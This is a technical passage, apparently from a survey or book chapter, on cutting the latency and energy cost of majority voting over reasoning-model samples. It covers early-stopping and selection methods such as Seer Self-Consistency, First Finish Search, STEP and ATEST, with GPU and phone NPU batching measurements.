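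In *Seer Self-Consistency*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this delay and proposed avoiding it by choosing the number of samples before the long reasoning starts. The software first has the model answer the question 64 times without reasoning. For a reasoning model, it marks the thinking as finished, as Ma and colleagues did, and begins the final answer. Each answer takes only a few tokens, and the model generates all 64 in parallel.

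The software then measures how much the quick answers disagree. It weights each answer by the average probability of its tokens and works out the share $w_c$ of the total weight that belongs to each distinct answer $c$. The entropy

$$E = -\sum_c w_c \ln w_c$$

is zero if all the quick answers match and $\ln 64 \approx 4.16$ if they are all different and equally weighted. A question with an entropy below a tenth of that maximum (0.42) gets one reasoned sample. Below a third (1.39), it gets half of the usual number $N$, and above that it gets all $N$. With equal weights, a split of 60 to 4 has an entropy of 0.23, so the question gets one sample. A split of 48 to 16 has an entropy of 0.56 and gets $N/2$. The upper threshold equals the entropy of four equally common answers.

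The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The usual number of samples was 8 on MATH-500 and 32 on AIME 2024.

| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | Seconds | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 93.9% | 29,800 | 8.4 | 74.4% | 344,400 | 158.6 |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 93.8% | 19,400 | 12.4 | 73.7% | 223,700 | 214.1 |
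| Early-Stopping Self-Consistency | 93.6% | 22,200 | 13.9 | 74.0% | 270,400 | 261.2 |
| Seer Self-Consistency | 93.0% | 17,700 | 5.3 | 74.1% | 315,600 | 151.8 |

On MATH-500, Adaptive-Consistency used 35% fewer tokens than the plain vote but took 48% longer. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, it was faster than the plain vote in five, by 12% at most, and Early-Stopping Self-Consistency was never faster. The reported times are probably the total running time divided by the number of problems, because a single answer is reported to take 1.1 seconds, and one GPU cannot generate some 3,700 tokens that quickly. A user with one question would therefore wait longer than the table suggests with any of the methods.

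Seer Self-Consistency saves little on hard benchmarks, because the quick answers to hard questions disagree and most questions get the full number of samples. On AIME 2024, it used only 8% fewer tokens than the plain vote. The method also lost some accuracy on easier benchmarks. On MATH-500, where a single answer scored 90.0%, it gained 3.0 points and the plain vote gained 3.9. If the quick answers agree on a mistake, the question gets only one reasoned sample, so voting can't correct it. Ji and colleagues found that the quick answers took less than 1% of the total time. In one test, they increased the wait for the first visible token from 0.02 to 0.23 seconds.

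### The arithmetic of the slowest sample

A plain vote finishes when its slowest sample does. It takes longer than an average sample, by an amount that depends on how much the samples vary in length.

Suppose the lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which a sample is equally likely to end at the next token however long it has already run. With eight samples running, the first one finishes after an eighth of the average length. Seven remain, and the next one finishes after a further seventh. The expected wait for the first $m$ of eight samples, in units of the average length, is therefore

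$$\frac18 + \frac17 + \cdots + \frac{1}{8-m+1}.$$

The sum is 0.125 + 0.143 + 0.167 + 0.200 + 0.250 = 0.88 for the first five samples and 2.72 for all eight. The wait for the last three is therefore more than twice as long as the wait for the first five, and the last sample alone adds one average length.

Stopping at the fifth finish also saves tokens. While $j$ samples are running, the next one finishes, on average, after $1/j$ of the time it takes to write an answer of average length. All $j$ samples write during that time, so together they use an average of one answer's worth of tokens per finish. Starting eight samples and stopping when five have finished therefore uses as many tokens on average as running five samples to the end, which would take 2.28 times as long as writing one answer of average length.

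Samples from reasoning models vary less in length than this. In *First Finish Search*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) found that the lengths of a model's answers to the same question roughly follow a normal distribution. In their tests, a single DeepSeek-R1 answer averaged 10,600 tokens. Of four samples, the shortest averaged 7,800 tokens and the longest 13,800, or 0.74 and 1.30 times the single-answer average. Exponentially distributed lengths would give ratios of 0.25 and 2.08. Normally distributed lengths with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean would give 0.69 and 1.31, which is much closer.

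The table compares the two distributions for eight samples. Time and tokens are in multiples of the average length of one sample.

| Wait for | Time, exponential | Tokens, exponential | Time, normal | Tokens, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 4.6 |
| First three | 0.43 | 3.0 | 0.86 | 6.5 |
| First five | 0.88 | 5.0 | 1.05 | 7.3 |
| All eight | 2.72 | 8.0 | 1.43 | 8.0 |

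With exponentially distributed lengths, stopping once five of the eight samples finish cuts the wait by 67% and the tokens by 38%. With normally distributed lengths, it cuts the wait by 27% and the tokens by only 9%, because the three unfinished samples are nearly complete.

For normally distributed lengths with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Agarwal and colleagues approximate the expected shortest and longest of $n$ samples as $\mu \pm \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The approximation is accurate only for very large $n$. At eight samples it puts the longest 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, but the true figure is 1.42. Both figures grow more slowly as $n$ increases, so each added sample delays a plain vote less than the one before.

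### When the remaining samples can't change the result

The software can sometimes stop early without any risk of changing the result. Suppose the leading answer has $v_1$ votes, the runner-up has $v_2$ and $r$ samples are still running. Even if all of the remaining samples choose the runner-up, the leader wins as long as

$$v_1 - v_2 > r.$$

With eight samples, five matching answers settle the vote because the other three cannot outvote them. A score of 4–1 does not settle it, since the last three samples could produce a tie. If the first five samples to finish all agree, the software can stop after 0.88 average lengths in the exponential case or 1.05 in the normal case. If the vote is close, it may have to wait for the last sample.

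Stopping sooner than this means estimating how the remaining samples would vote, and the samples that finish first are not a random draw. Suppose a model runs eight samples in parallel on a question it gets right 60% of the time. If every right answer takes 4,000 tokens and every wrong one takes 8,000, a vote over the first three to finish is right 99% of the time. If the lengths are reversed, because a tempting shortcut leads quickly to one wrong answer, the same vote is right only 11% of the time. A vote over all eight is right 71% of the time in both cases, with ties broken at random. Adaptive-Consistency's stopping rule would not protect against this, because its probability calculation assumes that the finished samples are typical of the rest.

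### Taking the first answers to finish

Stopping early works well if right answers are usually shorter. First Finish Search relies entirely on that tendency. It starts $n$ samples in parallel and returns the first one to finish, without a vote.

Agarwal and colleagues use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely an answer of a given length is to be right. If a share $\alpha$ of samples is right, with lengths that follow a density $f_1$ for right answers and $f_2$ for wrong ones, then

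$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{length } x) = \frac{\alpha f_1(x)}{\alpha f_1(x) + (1-\alpha) f_2(x)}.$$

For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, right answers to AIME problems averaged 7,200 tokens with a standard deviation of 4,800, and wrong ones averaged 15,400 with a standard deviation of 6,000. If both lengths are normally distributed and $\alpha = 0.5$, an answer of 8,000 tokens is right about 73% of the time and one of 15,000 tokens about 25%. These figures combine easy and hard problems. Easy problems have shorter answers and more right ones, so part of the difference in length comes from the problems' difficulty and does not help to choose between two answers to the same problem.

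In the main test, Agarwal and colleagues drew four samples per question. The table shows the accuracy of the first sample to finish, then the accuracy of a plain vote over all four.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, part I | AIME 2025, part II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2% / 73.2% | 86.7% / 83.3% | 66.7% / 60.0% | 93.3% / 80.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | 62.6% / 62.1% | 80.0% / 77.9% | 59.6% / 53.3% | 46.7% / 60.0% |
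| QwQ-32B | 65.2% / 64.7% | 81.2% / 83.5% | 59.9% / 69.9% | 78.0% / 81.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 67.2% / 67.7% | 76.7% / 80.0% | 66.7% / 73.3% | 86.7% / 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.0% / 54.0% | 23.3% / 40.0% | 46.7% / 46.7% | 20.0% / 20.0% |

The first answer to finish was more accurate than the vote on all four sets for DeepSeek-R1 and less accurate on all four for Microsoft's Phi-4. The largest gain, 13.3 points on one part of AIME 2025, amounts to two of its 15 problems. For DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, the first answer never beat the vote and was 16.7 points behind on AIME 2024. The time saving was more consistent. Taking DeepSeek-R1's first answer cut the wait by 43%, from 13,800 tokens to 7,800, and total output by 26%.

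Waiting for more than one sample to finish makes the method less dependent on one lucky answer. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues start $k$ samples, stop them all when the first $m$ finish thinking, and take a vote among those $m$, breaking ties in favor of the answer with the shortest reasoning. They call this short-m@k, so short-3@8 uses the first three of eight samples. With $m=1$ it is nearly the same as First Finish Search.

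They drew 20 answers per question from four reasoning models and simulated the method on subsets of up to ten answers. On competition mathematics, short-1@k beat the plain vote at small token budgets. For three of the models, the plain vote overtook it at budgets between 45,000 and 100,000 thinking tokens per question. With $m=3$, the method beat the plain vote at every budget, by about 2 points for QwQ-32B at 80,000 tokens and about 4 points for DeepSeek-R1 at 100,000.

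As $k$ rises, the wait for a plain vote grows because a larger group is more likely to contain a very long answer, while the wait for the first three answers falls. With five samples from a 32-billion-parameter model, stopping after three was 33% faster than waiting for all five. If answer lengths were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, the expected time saving would be 26%.

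Hassid and colleagues also compared the lengths of right and wrong answers among questions of similar difficulty, dividing the questions into three groups by how often the model got them right. On competition mathematics, right answers were shorter in every group, although hard questions took up to 2.9 times as many tokens as easy ones. On the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, right answers were not shorter. DeepSeek-R1's right and wrong answers both averaged 17,900 tokens, and the other three models' right answers were slightly longer than their wrong ones. On such questions, the samples that finish first are no more likely than the others to be right, so counting only those samples just makes the vote noisier.

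### When the chip runs out of memory

Some samples are slow because they have to wait for memory. The GPU keeps intermediate results for every token of every running sample in the KV cache. When dozens of long samples fill this cache, the software pauses some of them and frees their memory. The paused samples can resume when another sample finishes, but the software must first rebuild their intermediate results.

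Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden States as Early Signals* that when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on an AIME 2025 problem, waiting for memory took about 40% of the end-to-end time and writing took 59%. Their method, STEP, drops the least promising sample whenever the memory is full, so no sample has to wait.

STEP uses a small neural network that takes as input the main model's internal state at the end of each reasoning step, marked by a blank line, and estimates the probability that the sample will reach the right answer. Liang and colleagues trained the network for each model on 5,000 right and 5,000 wrong solutions to older problems from HMMT, a high-school mathematics tournament. They labelled every step by whether the solution's final answer was right, which is crude because a wrong solution may contain many sound steps. A sample's score is the average of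 the estimates for its steps so far, and the scores also serve as weights in the final vote.

With the Qwen model on HMMT 2025, STEP reached 70% accuracy in about 40% of the time that plain voting took to reach 65%. Both used up to 64 samples on one GPU with 96 GB of memory. Results for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 show how the time was spent on the same benchmark.

| Method | Waiting | Writing | Total |
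|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote of 64 | 1,526 s | 1,256 s | 2,782 s |
| STEP | 0 s | 1,024 s | 1,024 s |

STEP cut the total time by 63% but the writing time by only 18%, so most of the saving came from avoiding the queue. On GPQA Diamond, where the Qwen model's answers averaged about 9,000 tokens, the memory filled less often and STEP was only 12% faster than the plain vote. STEP would probably not speed up a group of eight short answers on the same GPU.

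The higher accuracy came from the weights in the vote, and dropping samples seems to have reduced the gain. When Liang and colleagues let all 64 of the Qwen model's samples finish on HMMT 2025, the plain vote scored 65.0% and the weighted vote 71.7%. With samples dropped early, the weighted vote scored 70%. STEP's weights raised accuracy much more than the confidence weights that Althoubi tested, possibly because STEP's network was trained on solutions that Liang and colleagues had marked right or wrong.

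### Writing many beginnings and finishing the best

Ren, Rosenfeld and Thompson (2026), in *Early Signals, Strong Decisions*, propose prefix-guided sampling, which starts many samples and stops them all after 4,096 tokens. It scores each beginning, finishes the highest-scoring 30% and drops the rest. Unlike First Finish Search, the method does not favour short answers, because every beginning has the same length.

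The scores come from the next-token probabilities that the model already computes. In one version, a token scores highly if the model concentrates its probability on a few candidates, and the score for the beginning of an answer is the average of its token scores. Other versions use the probability of the text or measure how unevenly the probabilities are spread.

The number of finished samples depends on the token budget $B$, the length $k$ of the beginnings, the average full length $T$ and the share $\alpha$ that the software finishes:

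$$M = \frac{\alpha B}{k + \alpha(T-k)}.$$

Qwen3-8B's answers averaged about 18,500 tokens, so one million tokens is enough to generate 54 full answers, or to start 119 and finish 36 of them. The second option leaves a third fewer answers for the vote, but they come from more than twice as many candidates.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much the selection increases the right answer's lead. Let $\mu$ be the average lead that one sample gives the right answer over the strongest wrong one, and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. For large $M$, the vote is right with probability

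$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{M}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $M$ down by a third and $\sigma$ unchanged, $\mu$ has to rise by about 23% to make up for the loss. This is easiest on close questions, where $\mu$ starts near zero. A small improvement there can more than double the lead, or turn a narrow loss into a win.

The scores only weakly predict whether a single sample is right. Ren and colleagues paired right and wrong answers to the same mathematics problem and compared the scores of their beginnings, using the version based on concentrated probabilities. The right answer scored better 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same kind of score taken from the end of a finished answer favored the right one 73% of the time. Scores from the beginnings can still improve a vote, because the vote adds up many small advantages. In a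 test with 200 samples per question, they raised accuracy by 0.91 points, while scores from finished answers raised it by 1.71.

Prefix-guided sampling needed fewer tokens than the same scoring applied to full samples in 54 of 60 combinations of model, benchmark, score and voting rule, and fewer than half as many in 27 of them. The largest gain in accuracy came with Qwen3-8B on problems from CMIMC, a university-run mathematics competition. With a million tokens per question, the best version scored 66.2%, compared with 60.7% for the best rival method and 56.3% for the plain vote. Ren and colleagues simulated these results by redrawing from 512 stored answers per question.

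The method also saved time when Ren and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on four GPUs. With 32 full samples per problem, the test run took 58.5 minutes. Starting 80 samples per problem and finishing 24 of them cut this to 40.6 minutes, although the model wrote 8% more tokens. Peak use of the KV cache fell from 94% to 75% because fewer long samples were running at the same time.

With a small token budget, the benefit is uncertain. At 100,000 tokens, about five full samples, the selection leaves only three or four answers for the vote, and several versions of prefix-guided sampling did worse than scoring full samples. The method also depends on the model being more confident when it is right. On GPQA Diamond, the confidence scores were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones than they were in mathematics. With Qwen3-8B and a million tokens per question, the plain vote scored 70.75% there,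 and none of the reported versions beat it.

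## Eight answers on one data-centre GPU: time and energy measured

An otherwise idle data-centre GPU can generate eight samples in one batch using about 1.6 to 2 times the energy of one sample. Generating the eight one after another takes about eight times the energy. On a server already full of other requests, a vote of eight also uses about eight times the energy of one answer, because the single answer would have shared a batch anyway.

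### Why a batch costs little more than one answer

To write one token, the GPU has to read all of the model's weights (its parameters) from memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 140 GB per token, according to *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), and the stored results for the sample's earlier tokens add less than 1.4 GB. The arithmetic is light in comparison, with only one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token of one sample.

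Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, studied how little of an H100 a model uses to generate a single answer. The chip's memory delivers 3.9 trillion bytes per second and its processors can do 835 trillion operations per second, or about 214 operations per byte. Generating a single answer needs only one operation per byte, so the processors would be idle more than 99% of the time even with the memory running at full speed. The researchers measured one matrix multiplication while Llama-3-8B wrote a single answer, and the useful arithmetic was about 0.11% of the chip's peak.

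In a batch, the GPU reads each weight once and uses it for every sample. The H100 also multiplies numbers in blocks of 64 rows. A single sample fills one row and the other 63 hold zeros, so eight samples fit in the same block the chip would process for one.

Reading the weights accounts for only part of the time. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters writing one answer at a time. On an H100, reading the weights and context of a Qwen model should take about 4 milliseconds per token, but each token took 14.8. Part of the difference is the time the host computer needs to launch the many small operations in each step. When Chen recorded the sequence of operations once and replayed it, the H100 ran 1.26 times as fast. Samples in a batch share this overhead too, because the computer launches each operation once for the whole batch.

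The chip still draws power while idle, which Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) call static power in *Where Do the Joules Go?*. In their measurements, energy per token fell by a factor of three to five as the batch grew, then levelled off. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared a server of eight H100s handling one request at a time with the same server kept full. On average, the full server wrote 11 times as many tokens per second but drew only 1.5 times as much power, so the one-at-a-time server used 6.6 times as much energy per token. This energy ratio ranged from 2.9 to 18.5 across the models and benchmarks.

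The saving can be much larger. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that raising the batch size from 1 to 64 on one H100 cut the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47.

### Where the saving ends

Each sample needs its own KV cache for the tokens it generates. For Qwen3-32B the cache takes about 256 KB per token, so a sample of 16,384 tokens needs about 4 GB. Siavashi and colleagues used an H100 with 94 GB of memory, of which the model's weights took up 62 GB. That left room for four samples of that length but not for eight, so a vote of eight such samples would have to run in at least two rounds. With very large models, the weights matter more than the cache. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up 670 GB, and each user's cache adds about 1 GB at 32,000 tokens, according to *BOOST* (2026).

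Each token takes more energy when fewer samples fit on the GPU at once. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on a newer GPU, the B200, with and without its reasoning mode. Chat answers averaged 627 tokens, and the largest batch was 512. Reasoning answers averaged 7,035 tokens, which cut the largest batch to 128 and raised the energy per token from 0.151 to 0.312 joules.

The other limit is how fast the processors can do arithmetic. Siavashi and colleagues estimate that, for the main matrix multiplications, the processors become as much of a bottleneck as the memory at batches of roughly 25 to 49. In their test of Qwen3-14B, with 16,384 tokens of context per sample, generating 32 samples at once instead of one cut the time per generated token from 10.1 to 2.4 milliseconds, a 4.2-fold gain. About half of the remaining time went on attention, the step in which the model refers back to each sample's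 own context.

Samples also share fewer weight reads in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. One Qwen model in the study has 128 groups of weights, called experts, in each layer and uses eight of them per token. If eight samples all need different experts, the GPU has to read 64 instead of eight.

### From one sample to eight

Kashaniyan and Jannesari measured the energy used by a vote on GPUs that ran one question at a time. They ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on an A100 and Phi-3-mini on an older V100, timing 100 GSM8K questions three times each. They measured accuracy in a separate run on 500 questions. The last column shows the average energy used per correct answer, which is the energy per question divided by the accuracy.

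| Model and GPU | Samples | Energy per question | Accuracy | Energy per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, A100 | 1 | 596 J | 51.4% | 1,160 J |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, A100 | 2 | 670 J | 51.4% | 1,304 J |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, A100 | 4 | 802 J | 61.2% | 1,310 J |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, A100 | 8 | 975 J | 69.8% | 1,397 J |
| Phi-3-mini, V100 | 1 | 631 J | 81.4% | 775 J |
| Phi-3-mini, V100 | 2 | 795 J | 81.4% | 977 J |
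| Phi-3-mini, V100 | 4 | 974 J | 86.8% | 1,122 J |
| Phi-3-mini, V100 | 8 | 1,286 J | 89.8% | 1,432 J |

For the Qwen model, the seven extra samples added 379 joules, or 54 joules each, about a tenth of what the first one used. They raised accuracy by 18.4 points, so each extra right answer cost

$$\frac{975 - 596}{0.698 - 0.514} \approx 2{,}060 \text{ J}.$$

For Phi-3-mini, the same calculation gives 655 J divided by 0.084, or about 7,800 J per extra right answer. Phi-3-mini gets more questions right the first time, so the vote has fewer errors to correct. The two figures also come from different chips, so the gap is not due only to the models. The accuracy gains have wide 95% intervals, 14.8 to 22.0 points for Qwen and 5.8 to 11.2 for Phi-3-mini, so an extra right answer could take about 1,700 to 2,600 J for Qwen and 5,800 to 11,300 J for Phi-3-mini.

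The Qwen model used little of the A100's capacity. Average power, calculated as energy divided by time, was about 113 watts for one sample, which took 5.26 seconds, and about 128 watts for eight, which took 7.64 seconds. The chip's limit is 500 watts. A single answer of about 268 tokens took about 20 milliseconds per token, although the A100 could read the model's 3 GB of weights from memory in about 1.5 milliseconds. Software overhead therefore probably took up more of each step than reading the weights. A more efficient program would lower the energy of a single answer, and the eight-sample vote would then compare less favourably with it on energy.

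The vote took 45% longer than a single answer. If lengths vary by 30%, waiting for the longest of eight samples would alone add about 43%, so the individual steps may hardly have slowed down.

### The same eight samples, one after another

Kashaniyan and Jannesari then kept the number of samples at eight and changed only how many the GPU generated at once. Both models ran on A100s in this test. The table gives energy and P95 latency relative to a single batch of eight.

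| Schedule | Energy, Phi-3-mini | Energy, Qwen | P95 latency, Phi-3-mini | P95 latency, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of eight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two batches of four | 1.63 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 1.97 |
| Four batches of two | 2.71 | 2.86 | 3.21 | 3.57 |
| Eight single samples | 4.64 | 4.86 | 5.77 | 6.12 |

The total number of tokens differed by 1% or less between the schedules, so a token count would not have revealed the differences in time and energy. Phi-3-mini drew less power when it generated samples one at a time (140 W compared with 178 W), but the work took six times as long. For the Qwen model, eight samples generated one at a time used about 4,740 J, almost exactly eight times the 596 J used for one answer. At that rate, each extra correct answer would take about 22,700 J instead of 2,060 J.

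Kashaniyan and Jannesari got similar results when they repeated the test on two more A100 machines for each model, with energy ratios between 4.43 and 4.88. The ratio was smaller on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions that the models answered in two to four tokens on average. On V100s, generating eight SciQ samples one at a time used 2.57 times the energy of generating them in a batch for Phi-3-mini, and 3.34 times for Qwen. The study did not separate the causes, which could include rereading the prompt for each call, starting each call and leaving the processors underused.

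Methods that draw samples one at a time and stop early can use more energy than a full batch. Adaptive-Consistency needs at least four matching answers before it stops. On a GPU handling only this question, four samples drawn one at a time from the Qwen model would use about 2,400 J, compared with 975 J for eight in a batch. Stopping early would halve the tokens but use about 2.4 times the energy. Kashaniyan and Jannesari recommend the largest batch that fits in memory. They also checked six earlier papers on drawing multiple samples, including the 2022 self-consistency paper, and found that none reported energy.

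### When other users fill the batch

Commercial servers rarely reserve a GPU for one question at a time. They normally use continuous batching, which *SLIM* (2026) describes as admitting new requests and removing finished ones between steps so that the batch stays nearly full. If requests are always waiting, seven extra samples for one user take seven places that other users' requests would have filled.

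If the A100 always has eight samples to write, for one user or several, and a batch from the Qwen model uses 975 J, a single answer uses an eighth of that, 122 J, instead of 596 J. A vote of eight then uses eight times as much energy as a single answer, instead of 1.6 times. The vote's 18.4-point gain in accuracy takes an extra 853 J, so each extra right answer takes about 4,640 J, more than twice the earlier figure. For Phi-3-mini, an extra right answer would take about 13,400 J instead of 7,800 J. If the same batch answered eight different questions, the Qwen model would get about four right, while a vote on one question gives 0.7 right answers on average.

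An A100 can run far more than eight samples of such a small model at once, so on a full server each sample would use less energy than this. The vote would still use about eight times as much energy as one answer, apart from the shared prompt. Chung and colleagues measured a larger model, Qwen3-32B, at 2,192 J for each reasoning answer with a batch of 128, so a vote of eight would use about 17,500 J. These figures cover only the GPU. Yang and Armour cite production data from Google in which the total energy of serving, including host computers, idle machines and cooling, was about 1.7 times that of the active chips.

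The time and energy an extra sample takes therefore depend on how busy the server is. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) found that changing the timing of requests so that the server could batch them better cut the energy per request by a factor of up to 100. A vote's extra samples fill otherwise empty places in the batch when the server is quiet, but they delay other requests or push them to another GPU when it is busy.

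### Stopping when the next sample costs too much

Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *ATEST*, built a method that accounts for GPU load. They first measured the energy needed for a vote over four Phi-3-mini answers on an A100, with and without another job running. A GSM8K question took 121.7 J when the GPU had no other work and 455.6 J under heavy load, 3.7 times as much. On ARC-Challenge, energy use rose 4.1-fold.

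Those ratios overstate the energy that the vote causes. The method attributes to each question all the energy the GPU uses while the question runs, including what the other job uses. Average power during the GSM8K questions rose from 77 watts with no other work to 431 watts under heavy load, and the other job probably caused most of the increase. That job was a program that multiplied matrices for up to 85% of the time, rather than a language model. It competed with the questions for the chip but, unlike requests from other users of the same model, shared no weights with them.

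ATEST starts with one sample and can go on to three, four, six and eight. After each step, it simulates the remaining votes to estimate the chance that the current leader would still be ahead at eight samples. $\Delta U$ is the amount by which the next step should raise that chance. A small cost model predicts the energy $E_{\text{inc}}$ of the next step from the state of the GPU, with a safety margin, and corrects itself after every step by comparing its prediction with the energy actually used. ATEST draws more samples only if

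$$\frac{\Delta U}{E_{\text{inc}}} \ge \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed minimum gain per joule, and only if the step fits within the remaining energy budget.

Suppose three samples give 42, 42 and 40. Assume, for illustration, that the next sample would raise the leader's chance by 0.06 and that the threshold $\gamma$ is 0.001 per joule. On an otherwise idle GPU, a sample uses about 30 J, so the gain per joule is 0.002 and ATEST draws a fourth sample. Under heavy load, a sample uses about 114 J, so the gain per joule falls to about 0.0005 and ATEST returns 42. If all three samples had given 42, ATEST would stop in either case. Like other stopping rules, it cannot detect a mistake that most samples share.

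The main test gave each method an energy budget and 500 questions per benchmark, while the load rose in four stages from none to heavy. A method had to refuse any question predicted to use more than its share of the remaining energy. Refusals counted as wrong answers. The table shows accuracy and energy used per right answer for this test and one without the competing job.

| Benchmark | Rising load, always four samples | Rising load, ATEST | No other load, always four samples | No other load, ATEST |
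|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.4%, 312 J | 62.6%, 192 J | 66.8%, 177 J | 63.2%, 191 J |
| MATH | 24.6%, 601 J | 42.6%, 371 J | 44.6%, 357 J | 40.2%, 415 J |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8%, 25.1 J | 79.4%, 19.4 J | 73.2%, 12.6 J | 79.4%, 17.3 J |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6%, 17.8 J | 71.6%, 16.2 J | 71.2%, 10.5 J | 71.6%, 11.2 J |

Under rising load from a competing job, ATEST was more accurate than the method that always drew four samples, and it used less energy per right answer on every benchmark. Most of its lead in accuracy comes from the other method's refusals. On GSM8K, the four-sample method refused 51.8% of the questions and got about 76% of the rest right, while ATEST refused none. Without the competing job, the four-sample method used less energy per right answer on all four benchmarks. ATEST draws its samples in several small rounds, which the schedule experiment showed to be less efficient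 than one batch.

Sampling in rounds also adds waiting time. The 95th-percentile latency on GSM8K was 1.08 seconds, compared with 0.51 seconds for a second version of ATEST that chooses the number of samples in advance and draws them in one batch. The second version was the most accurate on GSM8K when no competing job was running, at 68.6%, but it refused 42.4% of the questions under heavy load. It also needed trial runs beforehand that used 7.16 megajoules, about 47 times the energy the first version used to answer all 2,000 test questions.

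To check that ATEST was responding to the load and not just to a shrinking budget, Kashaniyan and Jannesari repeated the test with a budget too large to run out. When they also switched off the cost model's learning and hid the state of the GPU, ATEST drew 3.12 samples on average at every load. With learning switched back on, the average changed with the load.

At the heaviest load in the main test, ATEST drew only one sample for every GSM8K and MATH question, so there was no vote. Over the whole GSM8K run, it averaged only 1.58 samples per question. The evaluation did not include the obvious baseline, a system that always draws one sample, so it is unclear how much of ATEST's advantage comes from choosing when to vote and how much from voting less.

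### Why a 2025 study found voting wasteful

Jin, Wei and Brooks (2025), in *The Energy Cost of Reasoning*, also ran Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on A100s. Voting over five samples multiplied energy use by 2.63 on mathematics, 2.01 on programming and 4.69 on common-sense questions, and they concluded that the accuracy gains did not justify the extra energy. In Kashaniyan and Jannesari's tests, eight samples multiplied energy use by only 1.64 for Qwen and 2.04 for Phi-3-mini.

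Much of the difference comes from the single-answer baselines. Jin and colleagues ran 16 questions at once, so even their single answers were batched, and voting increased the GPU's power by only about 5%. They also reread the prompt for every sample so that each could use a different temperature. That matters most on the common-sense questions, where the answer was a single token and almost all the work was reading the prompt. Reading a long prompt already keeps the processors busy, so batching saves little. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) found that with ten-token answers, a batch of 16 cut the energy per token 6.31-fold with a 512-token context, but only 1.17-fold with a 4,000-token context.

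The accuracy results differ because the questions differ. Jin and colleagues point out that a vote of five can lower accuracy when the model is right less than half the time. Their ordinary models scored at most 48.3% on MATH-500 and 23.5% on LiveCodeBench. This explanation is incomplete, since a right answer can win without a strict majority, and an average below 50% includes many questions that the model usually gets right. The one-token answers also gave the models no chance to reach the same result in different ways.

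The two studies agree that voting uses more energy per right answer. In Kashaniyan and Jannesari's data, this energy rose by 20% for the Qwen model and by 85% for Phi-3-mini between one sample and eight, even with a GPU to themselves. Voting also raised the share of right answers in both cases.

Jin and colleagues found that models trained to reason made better use of the energy. On MATH-500, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.2% and used 135 watt-hours, while an ordinary model with 32 billion scored 45.7% and used 425 watt-hours. They did not test voting over the reasoning models' answers. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) recommends using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters instead of voting with the 1-billion-parameter version. Voting improved the smaller model's accuracy by 0% to 19% across subjects of the MMLU exam and used 72% to 177% more energy.

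Skipping the vote on some questions can both save energy and improve accuracy. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated what small models would achieve with a vote of five if the software knew in advance which questions to use it on. In all 12 cases, accuracy was 1.09 to 1.74 times that of always voting, with 23% to 30% of the computing. This is an upper limit on the benefit, because no real system has that knowledge. The models were also weak, with votes that were right only 15% to 36% of the time.

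## Voting on phones and small devices

Running a language model on a phone incurs no per-token charge, but memory and battery are limited and the user is waiting. The largest model that fits may have only a few billion parameters. Extra samples from such a model can add little time, because much of the phone's AI hardware is idle while the model writes a single answer. However, the main study of this idea used a second model to choose among the samples, and majority voting alone has brought less reliable gains on small devices.

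### One row in thirty-two

Many phone chips include a neural processing unit (NPU), a processor built for the large matrix multiplications in AI models. Hao, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied the NPU in Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones*. Most of its computing power is in a matrix unit, which reached about 12 trillion operations per second in their tests. That is more than 300 times the speed of one thread on the general-purpose vector unit beside it.

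The matrix unit works on tiles of 32 rows by 32 columns. A long prompt fills the tile with one token per row, but a single answer fills only one row at each step, much as on the H100, leaving the other 31 empty. Eight samples generated together fill eight rows, and the multiplication takes no longer than for one. Unlike a busy server, a phone usually has no other users' requests to put in the empty rows.

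As on the H100, the samples also share the time needed to start each operation. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, measured four Snapdragon phones and found that writing one token takes about 533 operations, each with a round trip of 20 to 30 microseconds between the CPU and the NPU. If none of the round trips overlap, they add 11 to 16 milliseconds per step, whether the step writes a token for one sample or for each of eight.

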